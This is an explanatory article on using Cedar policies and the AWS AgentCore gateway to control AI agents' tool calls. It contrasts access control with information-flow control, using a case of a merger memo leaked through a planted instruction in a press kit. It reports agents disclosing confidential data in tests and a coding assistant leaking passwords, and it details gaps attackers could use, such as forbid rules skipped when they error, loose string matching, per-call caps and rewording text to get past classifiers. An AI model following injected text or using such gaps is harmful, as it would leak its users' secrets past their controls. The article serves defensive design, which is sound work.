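# Cedar and other runtime policy languages for AI agents: what they enforce and how information still leaks

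## Agents, tool calls, access rules and information flow

A policy language lets administrators write access rules separately from the program that the rules govern. Each time the program attempts an action, an engine evaluates the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, an open-source policy language. Developers have long used such languages in ordinary applications, for instance to decide whether a logged-in customer may open a particular invoice. AWS now also applies Cedar to AI agents, in which a language model chooses the actions.

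Access control is harder for agents because nobody can list in advance what an agent will try, and a stranger can influence its choices by planting text where it will read it. Cedar rules can reliably stop an agent from using a tool it has no legitimate reason to use. It is less clear whether they can keep a secret inside a company when the agent has good reason both to read the secret and to write to outsiders. Computer scientists have worked on versions of that problem since the early 1970s.

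### The agent loop and the tool call

An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop to carry out a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt containing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, description and parameters. The model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as sending an email to a particular address. The program runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

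The model only produces text, and the surrounding program causes every effect on the world by acting on that text. The prompt keeps growing, so a document the agent reads in its first tool call is still there when the model writes its tenth. Once the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version, which can still contain secrets from the original.

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing and calling tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). According to the release notes for the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every call is a self-contained request with the tool's name in a header, so a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, can authorise calls as they pass. A company can enforce a policy on its agents there.

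### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material that the agent reads, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, attribute the weakness to instructions and data sharing one natural-language channel. The user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as plain text in the same prompt. An attacker who can type into the prompt can inject directly. Agents with tools also face indirect injection, in which the agent fetches the planted text from an email, a file or a web page while working for an honest user. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a real case, EchoLeak, in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files.

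Model developers do not expect training to eliminate vulnerability to prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering on the web (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Such attacks are harder to filter because a plausible request from a supposed colleague contains no telltale string.

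Some attacks need no instruction. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that lists the attacker's bank account number. An agent told to pay the invoice can follow the user's plan exactly and still send the money to the attacker.

### The merger memo and the press kit

Suppose a legal team uses an assistant with three tools:

- `read_document(id)` returns the text of a stored document.
- `save_note(text)` writes to the team's internal notes, which only the team can read.
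- `send_email(to, body)` sends an email. The team keeps an approved list of outside addresses to which the assistant may write.

The team has a confidential merger memo that it wrote itself and a public press kit that an outside agency edited. A user asks the assistant to summarise the memo in an internal note and to email the press kit to a journalist, whose address is on the approved list. Someone at the agency has planted an instruction in the press kit to add the merger memo to the email.

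A faithful assistant might read the memo, save the summary as a note, read the press kit, and email the press kit to the journalist. A model that follows the planted sentence can make the same four calls in the same order and email the same journalist. The only difference is that the body of the email also contains the memo or a summary of it.

### Why the check sits outside the model

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the usual argument for an external check. A designer cannot predict a model's output or rule out that injected text has shaped it, so the designer should treat the model as untrusted. The model can act only through the program that carries out its calls, so the control belongs at the boundary between them. In AWS's product, a gateway at that boundary refuses every call that no Cedar policy permits.

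A policy might permit `send_email` only when the address is on an approved list. Injected text can make the model try to email other addresses, but the engine will deny those calls however the text is worded, because it evaluates fixed rules on the request and never takes the prompt as input. A line in the prompt such as "never write to strangers" offers no comparable assurance, since the model reads it in the same channel as the attacker's text. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends human approval as another safeguard, but AWS warns that people who must approve everything tire of checking.

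The assurance covers only calls that pass through the gateway. For example, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, collected the variables stored on the computer instead and leaked live passwords. A gateway in front of remote tools may not intercept a local read like that.

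A policy author also has to know who supplied each value in the request. AWS gives the example of a discount rule that depends on the customer's tier and the order size. The tier comes from the user's login token, which the model cannot alter, while the model writes the order size into the call. Checking a value the model wrote is sound when that value determines what happens. For example, a policy can check the address in `send_email` because the mail goes to that address. Checking an extra argument in which the model declared the body free of confidential material would not protect against an injection, because the injection could make the model declare this falsely.

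### Access and flow

The approved-list rule is a form of access control. It determines whether a particular caller may perform a particular action on a particular resource, but not where information may go after someone has read it. Information-flow control sets rules for that, which a system enforces by following the information. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh present the two as duals. An access-control guard stands between a subject (a person or program) and the object it wants to use, while a flow guard controls whether information may pass from a resource to a subject.

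The legal assistant has permission for everything it does. It may read both documents, write notes and email the journalist. Agents in this position often leak information in tests. *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the data-security company Cyberhaven ran 100 simulated business tasks with five AI models, and the agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of them. The weakness Cyberhaven identified affects agents that have permission to publish externally. Cyberhaven sells protection against leaks and the tasks were simulations, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary office work. The result still casts doubt on the idea that a capable model will notice on its own what should stay confidential.

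### Confinement, and the rule against writing down

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service, a program that someone else owns. Access control can limit which of the customer's data the service reaches, but it doesn't stop the service from passing on data the customer deliberately gave it. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that poor work at least leaves evidence in wrong outputs, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

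Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three groups. The service can leave data in storage that the service's owner later reads. It can encode data in a legitimate channel, which is an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill. It can also use a covert channel, which is one not intended for communication, such as the load it puts on the machine. The assistant's email to the journalist is a legitimate channel, and the team cannot simply close it, because the user asked for the email.

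One of Lampson's remedies is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. This is safe, but the assistant would be unable to email anything. Another remedy, masking, lets the caller determine everything that goes into the legitimate channels. The legal team would then have to fix the exact text of the email in advance, and so do a good part of the assistant's work.

Military computer systems had the same problem with classified files. D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the US research organisation MITRE, built a mathematical model in which every user, program and file has a security level. One rule forbids a program to read above its clearance. A program with secret clearance could still read a secret file and copy it into an unclassified one, so another rule, the *-property (pronounced "star property"), forbids a program to write anywhere less secret than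 what it is reading.

Bell (1974) explains in *Secure Computer Systems* that a program that can read a secret file while writing to a less secret one might put secret information into the less secret file. That file's recorded level would then be wrong, and the system could no longer control access accurately. To prevent this, the system must refuse the combination of accesses, even if the program would not have misused it.

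Bell's argument concerned simultaneous access, but an agent can leak a memo it read earlier because the text stays in its prompt. Bell also exempted trusted programs if someone had demonstrated that they would not mix levels. A language model that follows planted instructions cannot meet that condition. Applying the rule to the whole assistant is too restrictive, though, because an assistant that works at the confidential level throughout could not email the journalist anything, even the press kit.

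### Labels and how they combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave a more general account, in which Bell and LaPadula's read and write rules become a special case. Each piece of data has a security class, or label. The relation A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B. The join, A ⊕ B, is the class of anything computed from data of class A together with data of class B. If a program computes a value from a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

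class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

The smallest useful case has two classes, L (low, not confidential) and H (high, confidential). Every flow is allowed except H → L, and the join of L and H is H. Larger systems can use sets of categories as classes. If one record is medical and another is financial, a report that draws on both may go only to places cleared for both kinds of information.

Denning derived the rule for combining labels, called the join, from what information flow means. Adding zero to a number copies it. If the sum of a and b could go somewhere that a could not, anyone could send a there by adding zero to it, so the label of a mixture must be at least as restrictive as the label of each ingredient. The flow relation must also be transitive: if A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C. So when each single operation is secure, every sequence of operations is secure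 too. Access permissions do not have this property. The assistant may read the memo and may email the journalist, and together these permissions let it leak the memo.

In Denning's sense, information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, even if nothing is copied. A paraphrase of the memo is therefore as confidential as the memo, and so is an email whose wording depends on the memo's contents.

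Confidentiality labels record how secret data are, and integrity labels record how trustworthy they are. Integrity labels follow a rule, which Girrens and Wang attribute to the computer scientist Kenneth Biba, that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher integrity. When two pieces of data are mixed, the join of their confidentiality labels is the more secret of the two, and the join of their integrity labels is the less trusted.

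| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Merger memo | confidential | trusted |
| Press kit | public | untrusted |
| Summary made from the memo alone | confidential | trusted |
| Any text made from both documents | confidential | untrusted |

The team's internal notes can receive confidential data, but the journalist's inbox can receive only public data. A good mechanism should therefore allow the summary into the notes and the press kit into the email to the journalist, and keep the memo out of that email, whether the model copies it, quotes a line or rewords it. The press kit can be sent despite its low integrity because the user asked to send that document, but its text should not determine what else goes into the email or who receives it.

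A mechanism can easily stop the memo if it is allowed to stop the press kit too. Girrens and Wang describe an existing system, FIDES, that keeps one label for the model's whole context by joining the labels of everything the model has seen. Once the assistant has read both documents, that label is confidential and untrusted, and a check based on it would refuse any email to the journalist, even one containing only the press kit. If the assistant had sent the press kit before opening the memo, the confidentiality check would have allowed the email.

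## How Cedar decides a request

A program that uses Cedar sends the engine a request each time a person or an agent wants to act. The request contains a principal (who wants to act), an action (what they want to do), a resource (what they want to do it to) and a context (a record of other facts, such as the time or the caller's network address). The program also supplies the rules and the data they refer to. According to the security page of the Cedar documentation, the program must confirm the principal's identity beforehand because Cedar does no authentication.

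### The legal team's rules

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) treats principals, actions and resources as entities. An entity has a type and an identifier, as in `Document::"merger-memo"`. It can also have attributes, which are named values, and parents, which are groups it belongs to. Groups can belong to larger groups, but no entity can be its own ancestor. The expression `a in b` is true if `a` is `b` or if `b` is one of its ancestors. The Cedar documentation recommends identifiers that are never reused, because a new employee who takes over the username `alice` would also get any permissions left behind for the previous `alice`.

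A schema declares which types exist, which attributes and parents they can have, and which actions apply to them. The legal team's schema could look like this:

```
entity Team;
entity Folder;
entity AddressList;
entity Notebook;
entity Agent in [Team] { cleared: Bool };
entity Document in [Folder] { confidential: Bool };
entity Address in [AddressList] { verified?: Bool };

action read_document appliesTo { principal: [Agent], resource: [Document] };
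action save_note appliesTo { principal: [Agent], resource: [Notebook] };
action send_email appliesTo { principal: [Agent], resource: [Address] };
```

The question mark makes `verified` optional. Someone on the team sets it to true after checking that an address really belongs to the person it is supposed to belong to. Suppose the gateway turns each tool call into a request of these types. An email to the journalist then has `Agent::"legal-assistant"` as principal, `Action::"send_email"` as action and `Address::"journalist@news.example"` as resource. The team writes four rules:

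```
// Read rule
permit (
  principal in Team::"legal",
  action == Action::"read_document",
  resource in Folder::"merger"
) when { !resource.confidential || principal.cleared };

// Note rule
permit (
  principal in Team::"legal",
  action == Action::"save_note",
  resource == Notebook::"legal-notes"
);

// Email rule
permit (
  principal in Team::"legal",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource in AddressList::"approved"
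);

// Verification rule
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
) unless { resource.verified };
```

Each rule, which Cedar calls a "policy", starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The scope follows in parentheses and can limit the principal, the action and the resource to a particular entity or group. Optional `when` and `unless` conditions can then test attributes and the context. The read rule lets the team's agents open documents in the merger folder, which holds both the memo and the press kit, but only cleared agents, including the assistant, can open the confidential ones.

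### An allowed request and a denied one

To evaluate a rule, the engine joins its scope and conditions with "and", negating any condition after `unless`. The verification rule becomes `action == Action::"send_email" && !resource.verified`. Suppose the assistant emails the journalist, whose address is verified and on the approved list.

- **Read rule:** The assistant is in the legal team, but the action is not `read_document`, so the rule is false. The engine stops there and never looks up `resource.confidential`, which an address does not have.
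- **Note rule:** The action is not `save_note`, so this is false too.
- **Email rule:** The assistant is in the team, the action matches and the address is in the list. The rule is true.
- **Verification rule:** The action matches, but `resource.verified` is true and its negation is false, so the rule is false.

The request satisfies one `permit` and no `forbid`, so the engine allows it. If the assistant instead writes to a photographer whose address is on the list but has `verified` set to false, the request still satisfies the email rule. It also satisfies the verification rule, which is a `forbid`, so the engine denies it.

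As Cutler and colleagues describe it, Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule and no `forbid` rule evaluates to true for it, and denies the request otherwise. A single true `forbid` therefore overrides any number of permits. Nobody has to write a `forbid` for every unwanted request, because Cedar denies any request for which no `permit` is true.

The order of the rules does not matter, because the result depends only on what is in S and evaluating one rule does not affect another. A reader of a long policy set can therefore treat each `forbid` as a fixed limit without checking whether a later rule undoes it.

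In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe how they used Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker, to prove order independence, default deny, the precedence of `forbid` and that evaluation always terminates. The proofs concern a model of Cedar of about 1,700 lines. Programs run a separate, much larger engine written in Rust, which the developers test against the model on millions of random inputs. Work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs in the validator, and random testing exposed another 21 in various components. AWS calls Cedar's decisions "provably correct", which is strictly true only of the model, though the testing gives good reason to expect the engine to agree with it.

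The engine can avoid evaluating every rule by filing each one under the principal and the resource in its scope, using "any" where the scope leaves them open. For the email to the journalist, the possible principal keys are the assistant, the legal team and "any", and the possible resource keys are the address, the approved list and "any". Looking up the nine pairs of these keys returns the email rule and the verification rule and leaves out the other two. Cutler and colleagues proved that a rule left out in this way could not have been true. In their tests with large numbers of rules, each granting one permission to one user or group, looking up rules this way made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average.

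### Rules that fail with an error

Suppose a colleague adds a new address to the approved list before anyone has checked it. The address has no `verified` attribute, so the verification rule fails with an error. Cedar ignores rules that fail with an error. The email rule is still true and no `forbid` rule is, so the engine allows an email to an address the verification rule was supposed to block.

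One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a similar case. A `permit` lets anyone connect to any endpoint, and a `forbid` blocks the administrators' endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork == true`. For calls from other networks, the program left that key out instead of setting it to false. The `forbid` therefore errored on those calls, and the engine let outsiders through.

Cedar ignores any rule that errors. Ignoring a broken `permit` can only remove access, which somebody will usually notice and report, but ignoring a broken `forbid` can only grant access, which is unlikely to be reported. Cedar could instead deny every request whenever any rule errors, but then one mistyped rule could lock everyone out.

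The engine does report the errors alongside its decision, and a cautious program can refuse any "allow" that comes with one. For an agent gateway this seems the right default, because a wrongly denied tool call costs far less than a wrongly sent email. The team can also fix the rule itself by testing for the attribute first:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
) unless { resource has verified && resource.verified };
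```

For the new address, `resource has verified` is false, so the condition after `unless` is false and the `forbid` applies.

### What the validator catches

Cedar's validator can find this mistake before the rule is in use. It checks each rule against the schema, once for every combination of action, principal type and resource type that the schema allows. For `send_email`, the resource is an `Address`, whose `verified` attribute is optional, so the validator rejects the original verification rule. It accepts the corrected one because it tracks which attributes an earlier `has` test has shown to be present.

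Checking each combination separately also prevents false alarms. The read rule uses `resource.confidential`, an attribute that email addresses don't have. When the validator checks that rule for `send_email`, it determines that `action == Action::"read_document"` must be false, so the engine will never reach the rest and the validator reports no error. In the same way, it can warn about a rule that can never be true for any combination, which is usually a mistake by the author.

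According to the documentation, the validator also finds errors such as misspelled types and attributes, or adding a number to a date. Ordinary testing can miss these. One Cloud Please describes a login rule that admits anyone using the primary site and, in an emergency, a special account. The attribute that marks the special account was misspelled. Every ordinary login succeeded on the first half of the condition, so the engine never evaluated the second half, and the typo would have surfaced only in an emergency.

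Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a rule the validator accepts will never cause a type error, provided the requests and data fit the schema. But validation is optional, and the gateway has to supply data that match the schema. The guarantee also doesn't cover arithmetic overflow or rules that ask for an attribute of an entity that is missing from the data. In *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, the access-management company Teleport tested whether validators flag these two errors, and Cedar's did not.

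### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar has no loops, and a rule cannot read files, use the network or change any data. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that Cedar excludes loops to limit how long a decision can take. Evaluation time normally grows in proportion to input size, and at worst with its square, when conditions compare sets. Because rules cannot change data, the engine can evaluate them in parallel and a reader can consider them one at a time. Cedar also omits regular expressions, because some patterns take extremely long to evaluate.

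The engine also keeps no record of earlier requests. Its decision depends only on the rules, the request and the data supplied with it, so Cedar rules are per-request policies. The engine treats the assistant's email to the journalist the same way whether or not the assistant has just read the merger memo. A program could keep its own history and pass it to Cedar as context.

These restrictions also allow Cedar's symbolic compiler to translate rules into logical formulas, treating the request and the data as unknowns. The compiler gives each formula to an SMT solver, which either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Cutler and colleagues designed the translation to be sound, so when the solver finds no violation, there is none; complete, so every violation it finds could really happen; and decidable, so the solver can in principle settle every question. They say no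 earlier authorization language had a translation with all three properties.

The hard part was the hierarchy of groups. Groups cannot form cycles, so no real data can satisfy a rule that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. Without that constraint, a solver will report a request that satisfies the rule. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a rule with no loops in its code can refer to only a limited number of entities, so it is enough to rule out cycles among those. Ruling out cycles among all entities would make the problem undecidable, and the solver might never finish or might stop without an answer.

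### Comparing an edited policy set with the old one

Suppose the legal team has corrected the verification rule, and a colleague then decides to simplify the policy set by folding that rule into the email rule:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"legal",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource in AddressList::"approved"
) when { resource has verified };
```

To check the edit, the compiler asks the solver for a request r and data d such that

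new(r, d) = allow and old(r, d) = deny.

The photographer's address is a solution. It is on the approved list and has a `verified` attribute, but the attribute is false. The old rules deny the email, but the new ones allow it because the colleague checked that the attribute exists and forgot to check its value. If the condition were `resource has verified && resource.verified`, the solver would find no solution to this question or to the reverse one, which would prove that the two policy sets allow exactly the same requests.

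Even then, a later edit could make the sets differ. If someone added another `permit` for email, the old `forbid` would still block unverified addresses but the merged rule would not, so the comparison is worth repeating after every edit.

AWS has released a command-line tool that compares policy sets. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates it on a photo-sharing application, in which one rule let users view their own photos and any public image. The developer split the rule into two permits and a `forbid` for private photos. The tool reported that the new set was less permissive, because the `forbid` also stopped owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into an `unless` clause on the second permit made the sets equivalent. Test cases would have caught the mistake only if someone had tried an owner with a private photo. The solver covers every request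 the schema allows, and in the 2024 experiments it took about 75 milliseconds on average to translate and compare two policy sets. Cutler and colleagues had by then proved the translation correct on paper, and AWS has since proved it in Lean.

A solver can only compare rules with other rules, so somebody has to decide what the rules should achieve. In *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes Cedar rules, and the symbolic compiler checks them against targets that a person or another model has reviewed. In 200 test cases, 178 of the resulting policy sets were equivalent to an independently written reference, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. The paper also describes an error that the solver cannot catch. A requirement lets band members download their own band's album, but the schema records only that a user has the role "band member".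 Any rule based on that role lets members of every band download the album, and so does any target built on the same schema.

These proofs cover only which requests the rules allow. For the legal team, the solver can prove that no allowed `send_email` request goes to an address outside the approved list, for every agent, address and arrangement of groups that fits the schema. It cannot prove that no email contains the merger memo, because nothing in the request or the data connects an email's text to the document it came from. The email with only the press kit and the email with the memo added have the same principal, action and resource, so they get the same decision. The gateway could put the email's text in the context, but Cedar's `like` operator can only match text against a pattern with wildcards, so a rule could catch an email that includes the memo's title but would miss a paraphrase.

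### How Rego and OpenFGA differ

Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent project, often comes up as an alternative to Cedar. It is a general query language based on Datalog, a logic language for searching data. It has no built-in "allow", "deny" or precedence between them, so each policy author has to define these. Rego rules can search data recursively, which makes them more expressive than Cedar's, but their running time is hard to predict and is exponential in the worst case. No tool can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so Rego cannot have a full counterpart to Cedar's policy comparison.

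OpenFGA follows the design of Zanzibar, the system Google uses to manage permissions in its cloud products. Developers define types of relationship, such as "owner" or "viewer", and store facts, such as that Ana owns a folder. The engine checks whether a chain of these facts connects a user to a resource. This suits document sharing, where permissions pass from folders to the files inside them. Zanzibar has no equivalent of Cedar's conditions on attributes, according to Cutler and colleagues.

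Cutler and colleagues also compared the speed of Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego. They wrote the same access rules in each language for a to-do list and for two of OpenFGA's own example applications, modelled on Google Drive and GitHub. For each size of application, they generated 200 random sets of data and 500 requests for each set, and checked that the engines made the same decisions. They timed only the decision, with all data in memory. Averaged over the sizes, Cedar's median time was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA's and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's, depending on the application. The times below are in microseconds, for the Google Drive example with 5 and then 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders.

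| Engine | Median, 5 of each | Median, 50 of each | 99th percentile, 5 of each | 99th percentile, 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | under 10 | under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 283 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 391 | 1,933 |

The versions tested date from early 2024, and most of the researchers worked for AWS. They acknowledge that the test also favoured Cedar in two ways. It used OpenFGA's in-memory store, which the developers intend mainly for debugging and have not optimised. Rego has no built-in group membership, so its rules searched the graph of groups for each request. Working out all memberships in advance makes Rego scale much better, but moves part of the access logic out of the policy. The differences hardly matter for an agent, since even three milliseconds is much less than the time a language model takes to write a tool call.

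AWS also commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to compare the three languages in 2024. According to a forum post titled *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, the firm listed threats to a generic system that uses a policy language, then judged how well each language mitigated them. Teleport and the security firm Doyensec later turned that analysis into 27 automated test cases, of which Cedar failed 4, OpenFGA 6 and Rego 18.

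Those totals are a poor way to rank the languages. The testers predicted many of the results rather than measuring them, including three of Cedar's four failures, and some cases do not apply to every language. Rego failed a scaling test with 1,000 sets but passed it with 10,000 and 100,000, which looks like noise. Teleport advises against using the results as a comparison. Individual cases are more informative. One tests whether an engine still enforces deny rules when errors occur, and Teleport lists both Cedar and Rego as failing. Cedar's failure, which was predicted, comes from its error-skipping rule.

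### Current standing

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects such as Kubernetes, accepted Cedar on October 8, 2025, according to the foundation's *Cedar* page. Cedar joined at the Sandbox level, the entry stage for young projects, so its acceptance is weak evidence of how widely companies use it. AWS uses Cedar in its own products, including its agent gateway, and names MongoDB and StrongDM among the outside contributors. The Cedar project on GitHub also has a Go version, Java bindings and a repository of code for using Cedar with agents.

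## How an agent's tool calls are put before a policy

The legal team's schema assumed a gateway that turns each tool call into a request about a particular document or address. Amazon's gateway builds a different request, so the team would have to rewrite its rules to use it. AWS enforces Cedar rules on agents through Policy, a feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Policy became generally available on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

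An administrator stores rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway, which checks each tool call against the rules before forwarding it. AWS's *Policy Overview* lists two modes. In `ENFORCE` mode the gateway blocks calls that the rules deny, and in `LOG_ONLY` mode it records the decision and lets the call through. Logging is a sensible way to try out new rules, but they block nothing until the team switches to `ENFORCE`.

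### From a tool call to a Cedar request

Suppose Dana, a lawyer on the team, asks the assistant to email the press kit to the journalist. The model writes a call to `send_email` with two arguments, `to` and `body`. The agent's program sends the call to the gateway along with Dana's token, a signed record that the company's login service issued when Dana signed in. The token contains claims, which are facts such as a user's identifier, username and role. The gateway combines the token and the call into one request:

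```
principal  AgentCore::OAuthUser::"dana-17"
action     AgentCore::Action::"LegalTools___send_email"
resource   AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
context    { input: { to: "journalist@news.example", body: "..." } }
```

The principal's identifier comes from the token, and the gateway attaches the token's other claims as tags, named values that a rule can look up. The action is the tool's name. The resource is the gateway, identified by its Amazon Resource Name (ARN), and `context.input` holds the call's arguments.

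The rules therefore apply to Dana, not the assistant. If Dana uses two agents, both produce the same principal, and a rule can treat them differently only if the token contains something that identifies the agent. Some gateways instead identify callers through IAM, AWS's general permission system. Those principals have an identifier but no tags, so a rule can only match patterns in the identifier.

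The bigger change is the resource. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can refer only to AgentCore's own entity types, and its author cannot define new ones. The team loses its `Document` and `Address` types, and with them the `confidential` and `verified` attributes and the merger folder. When the assistant reads a document, the only trace of that document in the request is the `id` argument. The read rule becomes:

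```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"LegalTools___read_document",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
) when {
  context.input.id == "press-kit" ||
  (context.input.id == "merger-memo" &&
   principal.hasTag("cleared") &&
   principal.getTag("cleared") == "yes")
};
```

The email rule changes in the same way. It now has to list the approved addresses and check whether `context.input.to` is among them. AWS's *Limitations* gives a maximum of 10 KB for one policy, so a single rule can hold roughly 300 addresses of about 30 characters each. Someone also has to edit the rule whenever the list changes.

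Listing the values a rule permits is safer than listing the values it forbids. If the document store treats `Merger-Memo` and `merger-memo` as the same document, a `forbid` that names only `merger-memo` will not block a request for `Merger-Memo`. If a `permit` names exact values instead, a request with any other spelling is denied.

AgentCore generates the Cedar schema from the tools' MCP declarations. The schema records, for example, that `send_email` takes a text argument called `to`, so the validator rejects a rule that misspells it.

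### Who sets each value

An injected instruction can change some parts of the request and not others.

| Part of the request | Who sets it | What injected text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Token claims | The login service | Nothing |
| Tool name | The model | Which tool the agent calls, though the rules for that tool then apply |
| Arguments | The model | Any value |
| Current time | AWS | Nothing |

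The most useful rules compare an argument in the tool call with a claim in the user's token. A shop's support agent might have a tool that looks up orders by customer number, and AWS warns that such an agent could fetch one customer's data during another customer's session. The condition `context.input.customer_id == principal.getTag("customer_id")` prevents this by requiring the number the model supplies to match the one in the token. The login service has to put the customer number in the token first, and AWS demonstrates a sign-in step that adds a custom claim of this kind.

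A valid token is not evidence that the user wanted the call. If text in the press kit causes the model to try to email somebody, the gateway receives that call with Dana's valid token attached.

### Tools the model never sees

An agent normally learns which tools exist by requesting a list from the gateway, which then goes into the prompt. Before returning the list, the gateway evaluates the rules for each tool using the principal, the action and the resource, but with the arguments left unknown. This technique is called partial evaluation. If no arguments could lead to an "allow", the gateway leaves the tool out of the list.

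If the document server also offers a `delete_document` tool and the team has written no `permit` for it, the assistant will not see that tool. It will still see `send_email`, because the rules allow email to some addresses.

A model could try to call a tool missing from its list if injected text contained the tool's name, so AWS slightly overstates the case in arguing that a model cannot try to call a tool it does not know exists. The gateway would still deny the call, so the team's protection does not depend on hiding the tool. A shorter list mainly keeps the model from choosing tools it cannot use.

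### What a rule may read

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which context fields rules can use. According to *Schema constraints*, rules can use only `context.input`, except that guardrails, which are classifiers that score text, can also use the tool's result, `context.output`. But AWS also publishes a rule that refuses refunds after 90 days by comparing an order date with `context.system.now`.

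The two statements are consistent if the restriction covers only data from the call. According to AWS's page on time-based rules, the service itself supplies the current UTC time for every evaluation. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* also uses `context.system.now` in plain Cedar conditions. The line in *Policy Overview* that rules out date and time comparisons is outdated.

An ordinary AgentCore rule can read the token's claims, the call's arguments and the time. It cannot query a database, read a document that a tool returned, or take earlier calls into account.

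In June 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* that rules could also use classifier scores for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data. Plain Cedar cannot express these conditions, so administrators write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds new kinds of condition. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a bank rule that denies a dispute filing if a classifier finds a Social Security number in the description with a confidence of at least 0.2.

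The legal team could use one guardrail to check the documents the assistant reads for planted instructions and another to check the emails it writes for sensitive data. The engine applies the threshold consistently, but the score is a classifier's estimate, and an attacker can try rewording the text until it scores low. Confidential business plans are also harder to recognise than Social Security numbers, which have a fixed format.

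### Adding facts before Cedar runs

A company can supply missing facts with an interceptor, a function that it writes and the gateway runs. AWS's *Types of interceptors* describes two kinds. A request interceptor runs before the call reaches its tool, and it can rewrite the call or answer it directly, in which case the tool never receives it. A response interceptor runs before the result goes back to the agent, and it can redact or replace the result.

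Request interceptors run before Cedar, so they can look up a fact and add it to a tool call's arguments, where Cedar rules can read it. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an insurance company that wants to let users in the EU see summaries of claims but not open individual ones. The interceptor looks up the user's location and adds it to the call as `geography`. A Cedar rule then forbids users in the EU from calling the tools that show individual claims.

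The legal team could restore its original read rule by having an interceptor look up the requested document in the team's register and add `confidential` to the arguments. The rule would then test that value instead of naming the memo.

The interceptor must overwrite whatever the model has written in that argument. Otherwise, injected text could get the model to set `confidential` to false before the interceptor runs. AWS's example function replaces any existing value. It also labels users missing from its table `UNKNOWN`, so a rule that forbids only `EU` would let them through, while a rule that permits only known locations would not.

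AWS says Cedar's evaluation takes less than one millisecond, while an interceptor adds the time its function takes to start and run. Changing an interceptor means deploying new code, but a new `forbid` rule takes effect at once, so AWS suggests using one as an emergency stop. Cedar's solver doesn't analyse interceptors, so it can prove that the rules deny uncleared users every document marked confidential, but not that the interceptor marks the right documents.

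### What the gateway enforces well

Gateway rules work best when a single call would do the harm and the harm is visible in that call's arguments. The standard example is a refund cap, such as AWS's rule that lets one user process refunds under $500. The gateway allows a refund of $450 and would deny one of $750. But the cap applies to each call separately, so ten refunds of $450 would all pass unless the policy can also count earlier calls.

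Rules can also give a role read-only access by permitting only the tools that read. In the insurance example, a broad `permit` lets everyone use every tool, and one `forbid` blocks policyholders from the company-wide summary. Rules of this kind need exact matching where possible. AWS shows a rule that permits transfers if the text `payment:process` appears anywhere in the user's scope, the claim that lists what the token allows. That rule would also permit transfers by a user whose only scope was named `payment:process-history`.

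Rules are much weaker when an argument is a program. The insurance assistant has a tool for querying the claims database in SQL, and Cedar's wildcard matching cannot determine which rows a query will return. AWS leaves that check to the database. The interceptor exchanges the user's token for short-lived credentials tied to the user's role, and the database returns only the rows that role may see, however broad the query.

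### What gets past the gateway

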